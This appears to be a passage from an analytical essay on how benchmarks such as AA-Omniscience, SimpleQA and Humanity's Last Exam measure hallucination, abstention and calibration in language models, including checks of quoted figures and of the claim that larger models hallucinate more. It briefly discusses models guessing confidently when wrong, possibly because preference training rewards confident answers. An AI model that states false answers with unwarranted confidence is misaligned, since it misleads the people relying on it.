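$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
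| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, even an answer with a 1% chance of being right is worth giving. A penalty of a third of a point for wrong answers reduces the expected score from random guessing on a four-option question to zero. Partial credit for abstaining also discourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $k$ points and an abstention earns $b$ points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $(b+k)/(1+k)$. Half a point for "I don't know" with no penalty for errors therefore sets the threshold at 50%.

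Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for mistakes in a benchmark's instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses 3 points. A model that follows such instructions well should abstain more as the penalty rises, a property they call behavioural calibration. Testing one model at several penalties would also reveal much more about its discrimination, because it would give several rows of the table at the start of this section instead of one.

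OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, without web access, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini ahead. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.04 points, and in almost every real use of a factual answer, an error does more harm than that.

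### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The most widely quoted abstention figures for current models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of factual recall, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Models answer in their own words and lose points for wrong answers.

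In October 2026, version 1.1 replaced it. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the Artificial Analysis methodology. The company dropped questions that had become too easy for models, removed those it had published, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, although Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored only 2 points lower on average on the new one.

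Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to $k = 1$ above, so guessing pays at over 50% confidence. The hallucination rate is

$$h = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

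The denominator excludes every right answer. A hallucination rate of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of a model's answers are wrong. It means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 80% of the time. With accuracy $a$, the share of all questions answered wrongly and the share of attempts that are right are

$$w = h\,(1-a), \qquad \text{right among attempts} = \frac{a}{a+w}$$

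where "attempts" leaves out partial answers. At 50% accuracy, a rate of 80% means that the model answers 40% of all questions wrongly and that 56% of its attempts are right. A rate of 4% means 2% and 96%.

A newer model's hallucination rate can rise even if it gives no more wrong answers, when the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 30. Its rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If its successor correctly answers 20 of the declined questions and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%. Comparing raw rates is therefore biased against more knowledgeable models.

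The company's Intelligence Index has the same problem, since it gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%. Suppose a model answers 68% of questions correctly and 22% wrongly, and abstains on the rest. If it turned abstentions on 1% of the questions into correct answers, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.11 for its hallucination rate.

### Checking the figures in circulation

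Secondary reports often omit the definition of hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, and describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That description can't be right, because the two figures would add up to 142%. The denominator should be only the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

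The most quoted set of rates from mid-2026 appears in a personal blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). The post took them from the company's chart in June: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2.

Two of the hallucination rates can be checked against the company's other numbers, because accuracy and net score together determine the hallucination rate. In the spring 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and a net score of 20, so it answered 37% of the questions wrongly (57 minus 20). That is 86% of the 43% it did not answer correctly, which matches the rate the blog reports.

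The June hallucination rate of 48% for Claude Fable 5 is doubtful, at least at its highest effort setting, which lets the model reason longest. In September, Artificial Analysis listed its accuracy at that setting as 65%. Combined with a 48% hallucination rate, that would give a net score of 48, but the top score on the same page was 44. For the model's net score to be 44 or lower, its hallucination rate would have to be about 60% or more. The June figure may describe a lower effort setting, or the company may have revised its results. The rates for the other three models depend on the blog's reading of the chart.

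In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Carbon's 4.2% was the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 11% at high effort and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%. The article may have confused the two models or used a different effort setting. It may also have calculated the rate as a share of all questions, since Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it answered between 4% and 5% of them wrongly.

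### The leading models in late 2026

The company's page gives enough information to work out most of the results for three leading models in version 1.1. The results predate the release of Claude Fable 5.2, and the figures marked "about" follow from the other columns.

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, of all questions | Right among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
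| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | about 59% | 11% | 54 | about 5% | about 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | at most 66% | at most about 53% | 48 | at most 18% | at least 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68% | about 69% | 46 | 22% | 76% |

Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate comes with lower accuracy. Its net score was outside the top three, so its accuracy is at most about 49%.

Hallucination rates have not kept falling in the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate than Astra. If Astra's accuracy is between 65% and 70%, it answers 18–21% of all questions wrongly, about four times as many as Gemini 4 Carbon does.

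In every 100 factual questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better model only if a wrong answer does less than about 54% as much harm as a right answer does good. By the formula for $k$, that ratio corresponds to answering whenever confidence is above 35%.

The comparison can't show which model has better error discrimination. To answer as many questions as Fable 5.1, Carbon would have to attempt about 27 more in every 100. It would need to get more than 35% of those right to beat Fable 5.1 on both accuracy and errors, and below 35% it would do worse on both. Measuring that percentage would require forcing Carbon to answer those questions.

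### Capability and developers' choices

Accuracy on this test doesn't determine how often a model answers wrongly. These figures are from the original version of the test, and those for the last three models are calculated from accuracy and net score:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Right among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 57% |
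| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 49% | 22% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 73% | 24% | 74% |

The two Gemini models are the most informative pair. Their accuracy is almost the same, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* from early 2026 puts the older one slightly ahead, at 56%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only slightly more than half as many wrong answers as the older model. Greater knowledge can't explain that difference. Google must have changed something that made the model abstain more often when it would have been wrong, without noticeably reducing the number of right answers.

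A similar change came with GPT-6 Astra in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The newer model answered roughly half as many questions wrongly. Abstaining at random would have removed right answers along with wrong ones, so the model probably abstains mostly on questions it can't answer.

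This is still weak evidence that discrimination improved between the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer on 92% of the questions it didn't get right, so it abstained too rarely for us to judge which errors it could have flagged. The newer model also knows more, so the correct answers it gained may hide others it lost by abstaining.

Progress within a family doesn't always take this form. When OpenAI replaced the smaller GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol in late September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an 8-point gain in accuracy, but the hallucination rate fell only from 60% to 54%. Together, the two changes reduce wrong answers by more than the fall in the hallucination rate alone suggests. If accuracy had gone from 50% to 58%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from 30% of all questions to 23%.

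In the test's launch results, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead in net score to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a positive net score, and that general capability was a poor guide to factual reliability. A year later, Google had the lowest hallucination rates among the leading models, while Anthropic's most accurate model had a rate of about 69%. Capability rose at both companies, so it does not easily explain this reversal.

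Preference training is one possible cause of high rates, since it can reward confident responses whether or not they are right. But the published results don't show which part of training changed between versions, so "developers' choices" is a conclusion reached by ruling out other explanations.

### Do bigger models hallucinate more?

The arrowtsx.dev post argues that very large models hallucinate more because they learn to always have an answer. Its main evidence is that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has a hallucination rate of 94%, compared with 28% for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. A comparison of two models from different developers can't establish an effect of size. The two also use similar numbers of parameters for each token, 49 billion and about 40 billion, so DeepSeek V4 Pro isn't clearly larger in terms of computation per token.

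The post's other figures don't follow model size either. It describes Claude Fable 5 as one of the biggest models in the world but reports a rate for it that is little more than half of GPT-5.5's. The sizes of the Claude and GPT models are outside estimates. In the post's demonstration, GLM-5.2 spots the flaw in a programming request and DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't, but this is based on one question and one answer from each model.

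Its headline comparison, that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2, is wrong if it is read as a comparison of the number of wrong answers rather than of hallucination rates. GPT-5.5 answers 37% of all questions wrongly. GLM-5.2 would give a third as many wrong answers only if it were about 56% accurate, nearly as accurate as GPT-5.5. If it were 30% accurate, it would answer about 20% of questions wrongly, a little over half as many as GPT-5.5.

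The lowest rate on the September page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. This is at most weak support for the claim, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. A small model with little factual knowledge can easily achieve a low rate if its training makes it decline most questions. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, is a counterexample among large models. It was over a year old at the time of the launch results, and The Decoder reported that it was among the more reliable models.

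Models of different sizes from one developer give a fairer test. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports SimpleQA results for three sizes of the same reasoning model. The last column applies the definition from AA-Omniscience to them:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
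| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |

The largest model answered more questions wrongly than the smaller ones because it declined so few. This supports the claim and resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in earlier model families. But the smallest model gave more wrong answers than the middle one, and 58% of the largest model's attempts were right, compared with 46% and 26% for the others.

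The older o4-mini also shows that small models can guess on almost everything. It was about as accurate as gpt-5-thinking-mini on these questions but declined only 1% of them. The two small models' abstention rates differ by 51 percentage points, almost as much as the largest difference between sizes in the table (53 points). Size may affect how readily a model answers, perhaps because almost every question contains something familiar to a larger model, but developers can evidently change that readiness a great deal without changing the model's knowledge.

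### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Abstention tests record whether a model answers or abstains, rather than how confident it is. The longest series of results on leading models' stated confidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the prompt asks for a confidence score with each answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. This measure gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers seldom publish anything comparable.

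As with ECE, a model that was completely certain of every answer would have a calibration error of about 100% minus its accuracy. The last column shows how close each model came to that. The GPT-5 result is from the benchmark's website. The last three rows are from HLE-Verified and cover questions whose text or answers its researchers had corrected.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error relative to complete certainty |
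|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 91% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 73% | 80% |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | 80% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, corrected questions | 48% | 39% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2, corrected questions | 52% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected questions | 50% | 27% | 54% |

The models from 2024 and early 2025 stated high confidence in nearly everything and were nearly always wrong. Later models have much lower calibration errors. Higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement, because the last column, which divides each model's calibration error by what complete certainty would have produced, also falls. This ratio was two thirds for GPT-5 and at least four fifths for the four earlier models, so the newer models must have stated less confidence on average. The rows for corrected questions aren't comparable with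 the others, because wrong answer keys make models look more overconfident.

A model can lower its average confidence without improving its error discrimination. GPT-4o, for example, could have brought its calibration error close to zero by stating 3% confidence in every answer.

The most recent models score higher, which limits how overconfident they can be. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of these questions, Artificial Analysis measured 68% accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. It still prompts the models for a confidence score but reports only accuracy. Even if Opus 5.5 had reported 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be about 32%, lower than Opus 4.5's on the corrected questions.
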